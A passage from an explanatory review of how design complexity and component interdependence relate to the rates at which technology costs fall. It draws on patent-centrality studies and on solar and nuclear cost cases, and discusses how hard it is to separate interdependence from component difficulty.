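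MRI scanners were among the technologies with the lowest counts, although Basnet and Magee give the MRI machine as an example of a product too complex to map easily. The machine may have many parts with few links each, which would fit the model well, or the words may miss many of its interactions. The study did not measure the number of components, so it cannot show which explanation is right, or whether products with many components improve more slowly than those with few.

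Inventors may also borrow more from other fields in some technologies than in others. Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, found that a patent measure of a technology's centrality accounts for 64% of the variance in improvement rates, about twice the share that the word count explains. A patent is central if it lies on many of the citation paths that connect other patents. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, report a correlation of 0.8 between centrality and the logarithm of the rate across 30 technologies, and suggest that central technologies gain more from advances elsewhere. They used the measure to estimate rates for 1,757 technologies. The fastest-improving were mostly software, which can be easy to divide into modules and whose developers can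 borrow quickly from other fields. A regression with both measures would show whether the word count explains any variance that centrality does not.

Singh and colleagues also mention that Magee and others found exponential growth in performance even where the number of patents does not grow exponentially. This is hard to reconcile with the cost model, because if patents track attempts, a constant rate of patenting should make costs fall ever more slowly. At γd = 3, a constant number of attempts a year would lower the cost by 21% between years 10 and 20, and by only 13% between years 20 and 30. Basnet and Magee avoid this difficulty by counting ideas from every field, but this makes the number of attempts harder to observe.

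### Solar panels and nuclear plants

Later studies have more often applied the idea of design complexity than tested it. *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020), by Malhotra and Schmidt, reviews how fast the costs of low-carbon technologies have fallen. According to a summary from IIT Delhi, Malhotra's university, it compares 12 technologies and attributes the differences to design complexity and the need for customisation. Highly complex technologies are hard to simulate or test in a laboratory, so engineers refine them slowly. Here complexity reduces the number of attempts, whereas in the cost model it reduces the chance that each attempt succeeds, though both mechanisms would produce much the same cost curve.

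Eash-Gates (2019) mapped solar installations in *Modeling barriers to cost change in solar and nuclear energy technologies*. A conventional small project has nearly 600 interactions among 30 or more elements. Plug-and-play designs, which need no professional installer, cut the interactions by two-thirds and the elements by half. The average number of interactions per element falls from about 20 to about 13, so these designs reduce both size and interdependence. If the rate of improvement later rose, it would be hard to attribute the gain to either reduction alone.

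Solar costs show a pattern like a bottleneck. Panels improved about twice as fast as the rest of the system, and by 2017 they made up only 13% of the cost of a home installation in the United States. But the rest of the system includes custom work at each site, which could explain its slower improvement even if links between components played no part.

The construction costs of nuclear plants in the United States rose between 1976 and 1987, and later plants of a standard design cost more than the first. Eash-Gates traces most of the increase to indirect costs outside the design of the hardware. The cost model cannot produce a rise, because the engineers in it keep only the changes that save money.

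### Interdependence or difficult components

A cost curve alone cannot separate interdependence from component difficulty, because its long-run slope depends only on the product γd*. Five linked components with γ = 1 give the same slope as a single independent component with γ = 5. Part of the ambiguity comes from how engineers divide a design into components. If they treat a motor first as one component with γ = 1, then as two halves that always change together, each with γ = 0.5, d doubles and γ halves. The chance of a low total cost is still proportional to that cost, so the curve is the same.

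It is also unclear how to measure attempts. Most studies use cumulative production, but investment, research spending or time could be used instead. If attempts grow only as the square root of production, the measured exponent is half as large, as if d* had doubled. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) similarly criticises cost forecasts for emerging technologies because they usually treat cumulative deployment as a stand-in for every cause of falling costs.

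McNerney and colleagues propose combining cost histories with design maps and assuming that γ is either the same across technologies or averages out. This would be a more direct test than counting words, but most of the maps it needs do not exist, and γ could easily differ between, say, software and turbines. They also suggest following one technology through a redesign that changes d* and checking whether the slope of its cost curve changes as the formula predicts. That would hold more of the other influences constant, though a redesign often introduces new components, which may change γ.
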